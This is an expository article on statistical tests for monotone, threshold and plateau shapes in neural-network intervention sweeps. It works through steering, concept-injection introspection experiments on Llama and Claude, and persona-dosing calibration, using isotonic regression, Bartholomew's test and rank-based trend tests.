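# Testing for monotone, threshold and plateau effects in neural network intervention sweeps

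## What an intervention sweep measures and what its curve can claim

In an intervention sweep, researchers change one part of a neural network by increasing amounts and measure the network's behaviour at each amount. Interpretability researchers, who study how networks work internally, run sweeps to find out what a part does and how strongly behaviour depends on it. Much of the vocabulary for sweeps comes from pharmacology. The amount of the intervention is the dose, the measured behaviour is the response, and a plot of response against dose is a dose-response curve.

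Researchers usually look at the plot to decide whether to report that an effect rises steadily, begins at a threshold, levels off, or peaks and falls. Data that support one of these claims may be useless for testing another.

### Interventions and doses

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a long list of numbers, its activations, which pass through a stack of layers. Each layer reads from a shared channel, the residual stream, and adds its output to it (see the 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* by Barez, Wu and colleagues). After the last layer, the model computes a score, or logit, for every token that could come next and converts the logits into probabilities.

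Steering adds a direction to the activations. If h is the residual stream at some layer and v is a steering vector, the steered activation is

h′ = h + αv,

where the coefficient α is the dose. Ablation removes or overwrites the signal of one component, for instance by setting it to zero or to its average value. Patching overwrites it with the signal that the same component produced on a different input. Researchers usually ablate all or nothing, but they can also mix the two states, α × ablated + (1 − α) × original, and move α from 0 to 1.

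Some experiments compute the response directly from the model's logits. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between activities marked A and B and compared the logits of the two letters. Steering towards "blissful" raised the preference rating of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and steering towards "hostile" lowered it by 303. These shifts are good evidence that the vectors influence the model's choices. But the experiment used only one strength for each vector, so it gives one point on each curve and can't show the curve's shape.

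The unit of dose is a convention. Sofroniew and colleagues give steering strength as a fraction of the average length of the residual-stream vector. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) scaled each vector so that a coefficient of 1 moves the average activation on text without a behaviour onto the average on text with it. They swept seven coefficients from −2 to 2. A threshold at dose 1 therefore means different things in the two papers. Plotting doses on a logarithmic axis keeps their order, so it cannot create or remove a peak or a reversal, but it can create or remove a bend. The response scale also affects the curve's shape, because a probability cannot exceed 1 and so flattens near the top even while the underlying logits keep moving apart.

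### A sweep with seven doses

Mechanistic Validity, an online framework for judging claims about what parts of a network do, includes a worked example with invented numbers. A researcher adds a direction that carries information about subject–verb agreement ("the keys are", "the key is") and measures accuracy on agreement questions. To catch general damage, the researcher also records perplexity, which measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text.

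| Dose | Agreement accuracy (%) | Perplexity on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.1 | 18.4 |
| 0.5 | 63.0 | 18.5 |
| 1 | 65.4 | 18.7 |
| 2 | 69.2 | 19.1 |
| 5 | 71.8 | 21.3 |
| 10 | 71.9 | 26.7 |
| 20 | 68.1 | 41.2 |

A reader of the accuracy column could report a rise, a threshold near 1, a plateau from 5 to 10, or a peak at 10. Which of these the data support depends on how many questions were used to compute each accuracy, which the example does not give.

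### Standard errors, p-values and power

Each accuracy is an average over a finite set of questions, and another equally good set would give a slightly different average. The standard error measures how much the average typically varies across such sets. For an accuracy p on N questions it is √(p(1 − p)/N), or about 2 percentage points for 70% accuracy on 500 questions. The squared standard error of the difference between two independent accuracies is the sum of their squared standard errors. If each dose in the table had its own 500 questions, the fall of 3.8 points between doses 10 and 20 would have a standard error of 2.9 points. With 5,000 questions per dose, the standard error would be 0.9 points.

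A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, a statement specific enough that one can calculate how likely different results would be if it were true. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of data at least as far from what it predicts as the observed data. Under the null hypothesis that accuracy is the same at doses 10 and 20, the 3.8-point fall has a p-value of about 0.19 with 500 questions and below 0.0001 with 5,000. By convention, researchers reject the null hypothesis when p is below 0.05. A larger p-value does not show that the null hypothesis is true, because a small experiment will often give one even when the null hypothesis is false.

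Power is the probability that a test rejects the null hypothesis when a real effect of a given size exists. If accuracy truly fell by 3.8 points, the experiment with 500 questions per dose would detect the fall about one time in four.

Paired comparison increases statistical power with little extra work. The researcher uses the same questions at both doses and compares the results question by question, so that differences in difficulty largely cancel. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculates the gain for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Two models with accuracy near 50% must differ by 11 percentage points to reach p < 0.05 without pairing and by 8 with it. Pairing combined with averaging over several answers per question reduces this to between 2 and 4 points. Sweeps suit this design well because researchers can run the same prompts at every dose.

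### Six claims about shape

| Claim | Meaning | Null hypothesis | Observation that would refute the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend (rising) | The response tends to rise with dose overall; local reversals may occur | Dose and response have no overall association | A reliable overall fall, or an association too close to zero to matter |
| Monotone (rising) | The response never falls as dose grows; a flat curve qualifies | The curve never falls | A reliable fall between any two doses |
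| Onset threshold at dose d | d is the smallest dose whose effect exceeds a stated negligible size | The effect at d is negligible; for each smaller dose, the effect is more than negligible | A smaller dose with a reliably larger-than-negligible effect, or a reliably negligible effect at d |
| Breakpoint | The slope changes at some dose | One slope holds throughout | A slope change reliably close to zero |
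| Plateau | Over a range of doses the response changes by less than a stated margin | The response changes by at least the margin | A reliable change within the range that exceeds the margin |
| Unimodal | The response rises to a single peak and then falls | The rise or the fall is missing | A reliable second rise after the fall, or reliable evidence that one side is missing |

A trend is the least demanding of these claims. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reduces each steering curve to a single slope when a linear fit has an R² of at least 0.90 and a positive slope with a p-value of at most 0.05. Meeting these conditions is good evidence that the curve has a trend and is roughly straight over the tested range, but it cannot rule out a plateau at the end of that range. For example, a response that gains one point at each of five successive doses and nothing at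 the sixth still has an R² of 0.98.

The claim that a curve is monotone is the null hypothesis of the test. Data can refute it, but failing to reject it does not show that it is true, and an experiment with little power will fail to reject it for almost any curve. So a researcher who reports "no significant reversal" also has to report how large a reversal the experiment could have detected.

An onset threshold depends on how large an effect the researcher treats as negligible. In the invented sweep, the onset is at dose 0.5 if effects up to half a point are negligible, at dose 1 if the limit is one point, and at dose 2 if it is five. *Mechanistic Validity* describes the threshold as the strength at which the effect first becomes detectable, so the threshold moves towards zero as the experiment grows. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, avoided this by fixing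 the effect size in advance. They steered with features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into simpler directions, and recorded the smallest coefficient that raised a model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points. They chose 10 because rewording the prompts alone moved the rate by 3 to 4. Their grid had nine coefficients from 0 to 20, so on a rising curve a recorded threshold of 3 means that the true value is above 2 and no higher than 3. If a feature never reached the target, they recorded its threshold as above 20, which statisticians call censoring. They used only 100 prompts, which gives a refusal rate near 50% a standard error of 5 points, so a chance increase at a low dose can still be mistaken for the onset.

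*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) uses "threshold" differently, to mean the steering strength at which a judge's average score for the model's first attempt is 30 out of 100. That strength corresponds to a chosen level of damage and is well past the point where the effect begins.

An onset also needs no bend. On a straight line that gains one point per unit of dose, the effect passes a two-point limit just beyond dose 2, and the slope is the same on both sides. A breakpoint is a claim about the slope alone. In the table, accuracy gains about 3.6 points per unit of dose up to dose 2 and 0.9 per unit from 2 to 5, which suggests a breakpoint somewhere near 2. (When the ordered axis is layers or training steps, the usual word is changepoint, which also covers a jump in level.)

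To show a plateau, the researcher must reverse the usual null hypothesis and test whether the data rule out a difference larger than a chosen margin. Accuracy differs by 0.1 point between doses 5 and 10, but with 500 separate questions per dose, the 95% confidence interval (roughly the range of true differences compatible with the data) runs from −5.5 to 5.7 points. With a margin of one point, this result would not establish a plateau. Noise can also make a flat curve appear to have a peak, because the highest measured point will have lower points on both sides unless it falls at one end of the sweep.

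### Four sources of noise

In *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models*, Chawla and Dhiman (2026) steered a single neuron in Qwen3.5-4B while the model played a texting partner. Three other language models rated the replies for interpersonal distance on a scale from 1 to 5. Average distance generally rose up to a dose of 0.4, with some "local reversals". At 0.5 it stopped rising and the replies became less coherent. Each point averages only twelve replies, from six prompts and two seeds. Chawla and Dhiman appropriately call their averages descriptive, since noise from several sources could have produced the reversals.

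One source of noise is the sampling of answers. Language models usually pick each token at random according to its probability, so the same prompt yields different replies. Averaging over repeated replies reduces this noise, but not the noise from the second source, the choice of prompts. Six other prompts might have given a different curve, and rerunning the original six can't show whether they would have. Wang writes the total variance as the variance between questions plus the average variance between repeated answers to one question.

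The third source is the seed, which fixes the random choices in a run. What a new seed tests depends on which of those choices it changes. Chawla and Dhiman's two seeds changed only the sampling of replies. A new seed for training the model or fitting a steering vector could change the model or vector itself. This is why Barez and colleagues count agreement across seeds, along with consistency across paraphrased prompts, as measures of a finding's stability.

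The fourth source is the judge model that scores the answers. In *The Coin Flip Judge* (2026), a judge agreed with itself on 86% of repeated trials, while different judges agreed with one another on 76%. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, scores varied two to four times as much between three judges as between repeated runs of one judge. *CyclicJudge* (2026) attributes more than 94% of the variance in scores on the MT-Bench benchmark, in its default set-up, to constant differences in how generously judges score.

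These figures are less worrying for a sweep because an error that is the same at every dose doesn't change the curve's shape. If one judge scores every dose half a point too generously, the whole curve moves up by half a point. An error that changes with dose can distort the shape. Chawla and Dhiman's replies became vaguer at 0.5, and a judge that mistakes vagueness for distance would produce a rise where another would produce a plateau. Scoring rules can also shift a threshold. Khan and colleagues counted refusals with a keyword classifier that caught 57.5% of them, and they conclude that their thresholds are probably too high.

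These sources have no fixed ranking. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), prompts explained 36% of the variance in answers' originality and repeated sampling explained 11%, but for the number of ideas produced, the shares were 4% and 34%. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) shows that averaging over items, prompt variants and repeats reduces the noise from each, whereas noise from the scoring method shrinks only if researchers use several methods. The unit of replication is whatever researchers must repeat independently for a claim to generalise. Chawla and Dhiman have 36 scores per dose, from three ratings of each of twelve replies, but those scores come from only six prompts and one neuron in one model.

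### The graded response criterion

Mechanistic Validity, last updated in May 2026, is a framework for assessing claims of the form "component C implements computation T in model M". Its *Criterion E2 — Graded Response* requires researchers to test at least seven intervention strengths and report the task measure at each. The effect must grow monotonically up to a plateau, and both a threshold and the plateau must be visible. A claim must meet this criterion and one on selectivity to receive the framework's second-highest verdict, "triangulated".

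The criterion names no statistical test, and the word "visible" leaves researchers to judge the curve by eye. A companion page, Mechanistic Validity's *External Validity*, calls for only five strengths, but it also calls for a monotone curve with R² above 0.8. R² measures how closely a curve fits the data, and it can be high even when the data reverse direction. For the accuracies in the invented sweep, the best-fitting curve that never decreases has an R² of 0.90, although accuracy drops by 3.8 points at the end. The same page does tell researchers to report non-monotone curves, since backup components may take over when an intervention is too strong.

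The framework gives a reason for each of the two features. On thresholds it holds that "A real mechanism has a threshold; random noise does not." The idea has some plausibility for networks with redundant parts, where other components can make up for a small disturbance and behaviour changes only once they no longer can. It has content only if "threshold" means a flat start, because any continuous curve that begins at zero effect stays below a negligible size for some distance. The framework also recommends fitting the Hill equation from pharmacology,

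E(α) = E_max × αⁿ / (αⁿ + α₅₀ⁿ),

where E_max is the largest possible effect, α₅₀ is the dose that produces half of it and n sets the steepness. With n above 1 the curve starts flat. With n equal to 1 it is steepest at dose zero. Experiments that remove a signal by degrees can show which form real components follow.

A rising curve alone cannot distinguish an intervention on a specific mechanism from one that damages the model generally, because both can produce a growing effect. A plateau is meant to help separate them. According to the framework, the effect on a specific computation stops growing once the intervention has saturated it, while general disruption continues to worsen. The criterion therefore also requires a measure of unrelated behaviour at every dose. In the invented sweep, accuracy is flat between doses 5 and 10 while perplexity climbs from 21.3 to 26.7. Saturation would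 produce that pattern, but so would a continuing benefit cancelled by growing damage. Experiments on perturbations that seem to do nothing bear on how much a flat stretch can prove.

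## Detecting injected concepts: how to fit and test a rising curve

If a language model can notice changes to its own activations, it should notice large changes more often than small ones. In concept injection experiments, researchers add a steering vector for a concept such as "dust" or "betrayal" to the residual stream and ask the model whether it detects an injected thought. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this on Anthropic's Claude models. Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the right concept on about 20% of trials at the best strength and in the best layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the network. It reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials without an injection, which puts its true false-alarm rate below about 3%. Strengths 2 and 4 worked best. The model usually didn't report weaker injections, and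 stronger ones made it ramble about the concept or produce garbled text.

In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a much smaller open-weight model. They published detection accuracy at every combination of eight layers and five strengths, so their sweep is well suited to working through tests of a rising curve by hand.

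### The Llama sweep

Hahami and colleagues told the model that they might inject a thought at a marked sentence, added the concept vector at that sentence's tokens, and asked for YES or NO. They recorded the logit of YES minus the logit of NO. Without an injection, this difference was −3.96, a strong preference for NO, so they subtracted that baseline and counted a detection when the result was above zero. They did not ask the model to name the concept, because a concept vector directly raises the probability of related words.

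| Layer | Strength 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.5 | 94.1 | 95.5 | 96.9 | 97.3 |
| 4 | 49.6 | 51.6 | 54.7 | 59.6 | 70.1 |
| 8 | 50.6 | 51.5 | 53.0 | 54.2 | 59.0 |
| 12 | 50.3 | 50.4 | 52.6 | 51.6 | 53.2 |
| 16 | 50.7 | 50.9 | 50.9 | 51.2 | 51.3 |
| 20 | 50.5 | 49.9 | 50.2 | 48.9 | 49.7 |
| 24 | 50.7 | 49.5 | 48.8 | 49.4 | 49.5 |
| 30 | 50.3 | 50.1 | 50.1 | 49.7 | 49.8 |

The entries are percentages, and chance is 50%. A "detection" in this table is a shift towards YES, even if the model still answers NO. At layer 0 and strength 5, where accuracy is 97.3%, the average shift was +3.19 logits. Adding this to the baseline gives −0.77, so the model still favoured NO on average.

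The rise is obvious at layer 0, and accuracy stays within 1.3 points of chance from layer 16 onwards. Layer 12 is harder to judge by eye because accuracy rises by 2.9 points overall but drops by one point between strengths 3 and 4.

### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression finds the curve closest to the data, in the least-squares sense, among all curves that never decrease. It assumes nothing else about the shape. The usual way to compute it is the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm:

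1. Read the means in order of dose until one is lower than the one before it.
2. Replace the two with their average, weighted by the number of observations behind each.
3. If this average is lower than the value before it, pool that value in as well.
4. Carry on until no value is lower than its predecessor.

At layer 12 the sequence is 50.3, 50.4, 52.6, 51.6, 53.2, and the only violation is the drop from 52.6 to 51.6. The algorithm replaces both values with their average, 52.1. This is above 50.4 and below 53.2, so the algorithm stops, and the fitted sequence is 50.3, 50.4, 52.1, 52.1, 53.2.

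At layer 24 the highest value comes first. Pooling 50.7 with 49.5 gives 50.10. Each remaining value is below the pooled average, so it is pooled too. Including 48.8 lowers the average to 49.67, 49.4 lowers it to 49.60, and 49.5 lowers it to 49.58. The best never-decreasing curve is therefore a flat line at 49.58.

An isotonic fit cannot show that a curve is monotone, because it returns a never-decreasing curve for any data. The two equal values at layer 12 do not indicate a plateau either, because the algorithm produces a flat step wherever it removes a decrease in the data.

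### Bartholomew's test

A test can compare the isotonic fit with a flat line. The null hypothesis is that the true response is the same at every dose. The alternative is that it never falls and rises at least once. The statistician D. J. Bartholomew published a likelihood-ratio test for this problem in 1959, and Vittorietti, Hidalgo and colleagues (2020), in *Isotonic regression for metallic microstructure data*, set out its derivation. Suppose the measured means ȳᵢ are independent and normally distributed with the same known standard error s. Let ȳ be their overall average and μ̂ᵢ the isotonic fit. Twice the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is then

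T = [Σ(ȳᵢ − ȳ)² − Σ(ȳᵢ − μ̂ᵢ)²] / s².

The first sum measures how badly a flat line fits, and the second measures how badly the best rising curve fits. Each pooled value is the average of the values pooled into it, so the difference between the sums equals Σ(μ̂ᵢ − ȳ)², the spread of the fitted curve around the overall average.

For layer 12 the overall average is 51.62. The first sum is 6.69 and the second is 0.50. If we assume each mean has a standard error of 1 point, T is 6.19.

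To compute a p-value from T, we need its distribution when the true curve is flat. If the isotonic fit to such data has L distinct levels, T follows a chi-squared distribution with L − 1 degrees of freedom, because the L block averages vary around one overall average. L varies randomly with the noise, so the overall distribution of T is a mixture of chi-squared distributions, called chi-bar-squared.

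With two doses the mixture is easy to see. Half the time the second mean is higher and the fit has two levels. Otherwise the algorithm pools the means into one level and T is zero. For k doses with equal standard errors, the weights are proportional to the coefficients of t(t − 1)(t − 2)…(t − k + 1), ignoring signs, a known result that Drton and Klivans (2009), in *A Geometric Interpretation of the Characteristic Polynomial of Reflection Arrangements*, prove again and generalise. For five doses the polynomial is

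t⁵ − 10t⁴ + 35t³ − 50t² + 24t,

and the coefficients add up to 120 once the signs are removed.

| Levels in the fit | Weight | Degrees of freedom | Chance of 6.19 or more | Weight × chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24/120 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 50/120 | 1 | 0.013 | 0.0054 |
| 3 | 35/120 | 2 | 0.045 | 0.0132 |
| 4 | 10/120 | 3 | 0.103 | 0.0086 |
| 5 | 1/120 | 4 | 0.186 | 0.0015 |

The last column adds up to a p-value of 0.029, so the test rejects a flat line at the assumed standard error. This p-value is valid only if the researcher chose the direction beforehand. If they would also have reported a falling curve, the p-value doubles to 0.057.

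The ordinary chi-squared test, which ignores the order of the doses, uses only the first sum. For the same data, it gives a statistic of 6.69 with four degrees of freedom and a p-value of 0.15. This test has to allow for every possible pattern of differences among the five means. Chacko's *Testing Homogeneity Against Ordered Alternatives* gives this as the reason for using an ordered test, which concentrates its power on the patterns the researcher expects.

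If the standard errors differ between doses, the weights change and a simulation is simpler than a formula. Vittorietti and colleagues generate artificial data from the best-fitting flat line, using the estimated variance of each group, and count how often the simulated statistic exceeds the observed one. They used this method to test whether a measure of crystal distortion rises with the number of carbide particles in a steel sample. Their groups had 340, 211, 54 and 18 observations, and the p-values ranged from 0.009 to 0.032 depending on what they assumed about the variances.

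### How large is the standard error?

The result for layer 12 depends heavily on the assumed standard error. T is inversely proportional to s², so a standard error of 5 points reduces T from 6.19 to 0.25 and raises the p-value to 0.60. The p-value rises above 0.05 once the standard error exceeds about 1.1 points.

Hahami and colleagues report no standard errors for their table. They tested 10 concept vectors on 10 sentences at each of 40 combinations of layer and strength, which gives 100 runs per entry and 4,000 in total. With 100 independent yes/no outcomes and accuracy near 50%, the standard error is 5 points. Reducing it to 1.1 points would take about 2,000 outcomes per entry.

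But 100 yes/no outcomes can only produce whole percentages, and the table has entries such as 50.3 and 52.6. Either the accuracies come from more trials than the paper describes or they were not calculated from simple counts, and the paper does not specify which.

The means are also too close together for independent errors of 5 points. With errors that large, five means would be as close together as those at layer 12 less than 1% of the time. At layers 16 to 30, the typical scatter between strengths is even smaller, about half a point. If the standard error at layer 12 were also half a point, the p-value would be below 0.001. That assumption is risky, because late injections have few layers left in which to affect the output and may therefore produce less noise.

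The scatter may be small because the errors at different strengths are correlated. Hahami and colleagues used the same ten concept vectors at every strength. Any quirk of a vector that affects all strengths equally cancels out in comparisons between them, but other quirks grow with strength. A vector that happens to push towards YES will push harder at strength 5 than at strength 1, so an unlucky choice of ten vectors could produce a smooth rise with very little scatter. For a claim about concepts in general, the unit of replication is the vector, so a safer analysis would compute one slope per vector and test whether the mean of the ten slopes is greater than zero.

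None of this changes the conclusion about the earliest layers. Even with a standard error of 5 points, Bartholomew's test gives a p-value of about 0.003 at layer 4 and far below one in a million at layer 0.

### Other tests for a trend

The simplest alternative is a linear contrast, which multiplies the means at the five doses by −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 and adds the results. At layer 12 the contrast is 7.0 points. Its standard error is √10 times s, the standard error of a single mean. If s is 1 point, that is 3.16 points, so the contrast is 2.21 standard errors above zero.

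Bartholomew's statistic is closely related. *Bartholomew's tests for ordered alternatives*, a web page, defines a version of it as the largest value that any contrast with never-decreasing weights can reach. At layer 12 that maximum is √6.19, or 2.49 standard errors. The linear contrast is nearly as large because the data are close to a straight line, and its p-value is lower because it needs no correction for searching over other shapes.

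Rank methods use only the order of the responses. Kendall's tau depends on how many pairs of doses have responses in the expected order. At layer 12, nine of the ten pairs do, so tau is 0.8. Spearman's correlation, computed from the ranks, is 0.9. Only five of the 120 possible orders of five values match the expected order at least this well, so both statistics have a one-sided p-value of 5/120, or 0.042.

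| Test on layer 12 | Result at s = 1 | p if s = 1 | p if s = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared, ignoring order | 6.69 | 0.15 | 0.99 |
| Bartholomew | 6.19 | 0.03 | 0.60 |
| Linear contrast, one-sided | 2.21 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| Kendall or Spearman, one-sided | 0.8 or 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Kendall's and Spearman's p-values do not depend on the assumed standard error, which is useful when a paper reports none, but they also do not depend on the size of the effect. At layer 16, accuracy never falls, and it rises by 0.6 points in total. The exact rank p-value is 2/120, or 0.017, while Bartholomew's test with an assumed standard error of 1 gives a p-value of 0.61.

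The Jonckheere–Terpstra test applies the same idea to individual trials. For every pair of doses, the researcher compares each trial at the lower dose with each trial at the higher one and counts how often the higher dose has the larger response, with ties counting half. *A Distribution-Free k-Sample Test Against Ordered Alternatives* (Jonckheere, 1954) proposed the test for data that need not follow a normal distribution. For the Llama sweep, the adjusted logit differences would suit the test better than the yes/no outcomes, which don't record the size of each shift. The test still treats trials as independent, so it would count ten sentences steered with one vector as ten pieces of evidence about concepts in general.

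No trend test is best for every shape. *Trend tests for the evaluation of exposure-response relationships in epidemiological exposure studies* (Hothorn, Vaeth and Hothorn, 2009) gives the example of a response that stays flat until the highest dose. The most powerful contrast then compares the highest dose with the average of all the others, but it loses much of its power if the response jumps at the first step and stays level. Bartholomew's test is a compromise. For invented means of 50, 50, 50, 50 and 53 with a standard error of 1, it gives p = 0.018 and the linear contrast gives p = 0.029, whereas at layer 12 the linear contrast gave the smaller p-value. In simulations cited in *A Survival-Adjusted Quantal-Response Test for Analysis of Tumor Incidence Rates*, a paper on animal cancer studies, an isotonic test did better than a standard trend test when tumour rates rose nonlinearly with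 dose, though it may have less power when the rise is linear.

A linear contrast also depends on the numbers assigned to the doses. *A Comparison of Exact Tests for Trend with Binary Endpoints* (Consiglio, Shan and Wilding, 2014) illustrates this with the Cochran–Armitage test, the usual linear trend test for yes/no data. In an invented experiment with 10 subjects per dose, 0, 1, 4 and 3 subjects respond at doses of 0, 2.5, 25 and 250. The p-value is 0.26 with the raw doses and 0.03 with their logarithms. Bartholomew's test and the rank tests use only the order of the doses, so they give the same result on either scale.

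Hahami and colleagues spaced their strengths evenly from 1 to 5, so the choice of scale matters little there. It matters in their follow-up, *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (Hahami, Sinha and Jain, 2026), where one sweep uses strengths of 1, 2, 5, 10, 50 and 250. A linear contrast in the raw strengths would do little more than compare 250 with the other strengths.

With small samples, the standard large-sample cut-offs for Bartholomew's test can also produce more than 5% false positives. Consiglio and colleagues found this with groups of 10 or 20 and recommend exact tests. These compute the probability of each possible table of results if the true curve were flat, then add up the probabilities of the tables at least as extreme as the observed one.

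### Perfect order and monotone curves

Readers of a plot often take a perfectly ordered set of points as proof of a dose-response relationship. If the true curve is flat and the noise is independent and alike at every dose, all k! orders of k points are equally likely, so the chance of a perfect rise is 1/k!. That is 1 in 6 for three doses, 1 in 24 for four, 1 in 120 for five and 1 in 5,040 for seven. A three-dose sweep can therefore never reach p < 0.05 on order alone. (A search through eight layers gives chance more opportunities, which calls for a correction across layers.)

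A drop between neighbouring means is weak evidence against a rise. The slope at layer 12 is about 0.7 points per unit of strength. If that were the true slope and each mean had a standard error of 1 point, any two neighbouring means would come out in the wrong order 31% of the time, so the drop from 52.6 to 51.6 is unremarkable.

Rejecting a flat line does not show that the curve is monotone. The null hypothesis of every ordered test above is that nothing changes, and a curve that rises a long way and then falls a little contradicts that too. In the invented seven-dose sweep on subject–verb agreement, with 5,000 questions per dose, the final drop rules out a monotone curve, yet Bartholomew's statistic is close to 200, which is overwhelming evidence against a flat line. Chang, Chin and colleagues (2013), in *Using the Bernoulli trial approaches for detecting ordered alternatives*, conclude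 from simulations that tests of this kind frequently find an ordered trend where none exists. Testing whether a curve ever reverses requires a different null hypothesis, that the curve is monotone.

A significant result at layer 12 would support the claim that accuracy tends to rise with strength, as the data already do at layers 0 and 4. A rising trend alone does not establish whether the model detects anything.

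### The control questions

Hahami and colleagues repeated the injections but replaced the question about injected thoughts with factual questions whose answer is plainly no, such as "Can humans breathe underwater without equipment?" If the model were detecting injections, the shift towards YES should appear for the detection question and be close to zero for the factual ones.

The two shifts were almost identical. At layer 0 and strength 5, the injection moved the detection question by +3.19 logits and the factual questions by +3.22. Across all 40 combinations of layer and strength, the correlation between the shifts was 0.999, though it would also be close to 1 if the detection question always moved twice as far as the factual ones. The difference between the shifts is stronger evidence that they match. The follow-up paper reports that it averaged −0.006 logits, with a spread of ±0.033.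 The trend in the table is real, at least in the early layers, but it is a trend in how readily the model says yes. The curve to test for detection is therefore the difference between the two shifts at each strength, which shows almost no effect.

The bias towards affirmative answers that Hahami and colleagues describe appears only in the first layers. Averaged over the five strengths, the shift is +1.65 logits at layer 0 and +0.49 at layer 4, but negative from layer 8 onwards. At layer 12 it is −0.33 for the detection question and −0.32 for the factual ones. Accuracy at that layer is slightly above 50% even though injection made YES less likely on average, which is another reason to give its 2.9-point rise little weight.

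Steering can act on answer labels in other tasks too. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) found that, in a task with labels such as "entailment" and "contradiction", steering in late layers worked mainly by changing which label the model preferred.

Researchers can also reverse the question and ask whether a sentence is free of injected thoughts. A bias towards yes would then lower the measured detection rate instead of raising it. But a failure on the reversed question would be hard to interpret. In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked several models, including Llama-3.1-8B, whether a proposed answer was incorrect instead of correct. The models' replies became unreliable, although their activations still carried a usable judgment of the answer.

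Lindsey ran the same kind of control on Claude Opus 4.1 and, unlike in Llama, found no increase in affirmative answers to unrelated questions. Lindsey's main test also required the model to name the concept, and a general tendency to say yes would not help it do that.

Llama may also have some sensitivity to injections that doesn't show up in its yes/no answers. Hahami and colleagues injected a concept into one of ten sentences and asked the model which sentence it was, so a bias towards yes gave no advantage. At layer 2 and strength 5, the model chose correctly 88% of the time, against 10% by chance. When they injected two sentences at different strengths and asked which injection was stronger, accuracy reached 83% at layer 3, against 50% by chance. These are the best results from large grids of settings, but the margins over chance are too wide for selection to explain. Both abilities disappeared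 when the injection was in later layers.

Good performance on such tasks does not show what the model is detecting. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added a condition in which they left the activations alone and told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had passed the ordinary yes/no test with few false alarms, frequently reported these prompts as injected thoughts. When Singh and colleagues added "the prompt was manipulated" as a third answer, neither model could reliably distinguish manipulated prompts from injected thoughts. The models may therefore be reacting to anything unusual, and that reaction could also grow stronger with dose.

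## Requesting a trait at a chosen intensity: how to test that a curve never reverses

The same steering coefficient can make one model mildly flattering and another absurdly so. Researchers who want a particular degree of flattery therefore have to measure the response at several coefficients and use the resulting curve to find the one that produces the score they want. Jin, Wang and colleagues did this for seven traits in three open-weight models in *Persona Dosing* (2026). For lottery and ultimatum games, *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) describes a similar method, a two-stage search for the steering strength that makes a simulated player switch choices at a chosen point.

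Each trait score corresponds to a single dose only if the curve never reverses. If the score climbs to 80 and then falls to 60, two doses produce a score of 70, and the larger one may do more damage to the text.

### From a requested score to a strength

Jin and colleagues trained a small network, the controller, to shift a model's activations at one layer towards a trait described in words. The controller does this in three steps, each time computing a direction from the current activation and moving the activation part of the way. The dose is the "flow time" T, which sets how far the activation moves. At T = 0 the model is unchanged.

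The calibration works as follows:

1. Split the 20 questions for a trait into ten calibration questions and ten test questions.
2. Generate ten answers to each calibration question at 13 strengths, from T = 0 to T = 3 in steps of 0.25. A judge model, GPT-4.1-mini, scores each answer for the trait from 0 to 100 and, separately, for coherence.
3. Fit an isotonic curve ŝ to the 13 means and join the fitted points with straight lines.
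4. For a requested score r, select the smallest strength at which the fitted curve reaches r, or u*(r) = inf{u : ŝ(u) ≥ r}. Then generate ten answers to each test question at that strength.

Jin and colleagues requested scores of 20, 40, 60 and 80 for each trait, which makes 28 requests per model. They called a request unreachable if the requested score lay outside the range of the fitted curve.

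| Model | Reachable requests | Mean error on test questions | Reachable, with mean coherence of at least 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22 of 28 | 6.1 points | 19 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20 of 28 | 6.2 points | 20 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 14 of 28 | 4.7 points | 13 |

The error is the absolute difference between the requested score and the mean score on the test questions. Gemma has the smallest error but also the fewest reachable requests, so these averages can't be used to rank the models. Some requests were unreachable because the model already showed too much of the trait. Llama, for example, was so optimistic without steering that only a request for 80 fell within its range.

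### Where the requests missed

A few requests missed by far more than the average. When Jin and colleagues asked Llama for "hallucinating" (stating invented facts with confidence) at 20, they got 38.3. The largest miss was on Qwen, where they asked for the same trait at 80 and got 61.3.

Both misses shrank but persisted after Jin and colleagues trained the controllers further and recalibrated them, leaving errors of 12.0 points on Llama and 15.5 on Qwen. Random variation in the sampled answers is unlikely to produce the same two misses twice. More likely, the ten test questions differ from the ten calibration questions in how readily they elicit invented facts. Sampling more answers per question would not fix this, because the unit of replication is the question.

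By contrast, the test mean on Llama was only 9 to 11 for four of the six traits with a reachable target of 20. Straight-line interpolation may be partly responsible. For humour, the strengths selected for targets of 20 and 40 were T = 0.357 and T = 0.475. Both lie on the same straight segment, so the fitted curve must have risen from about 2 at T = 0.25 to about 44 at T = 0.5. If the true curve rises slowly at first and then steepens over that interval, it runs below the straight line, and the strength selected for 20 is too small. Measuring a few more strengths in the interval would show whether this is the reason.

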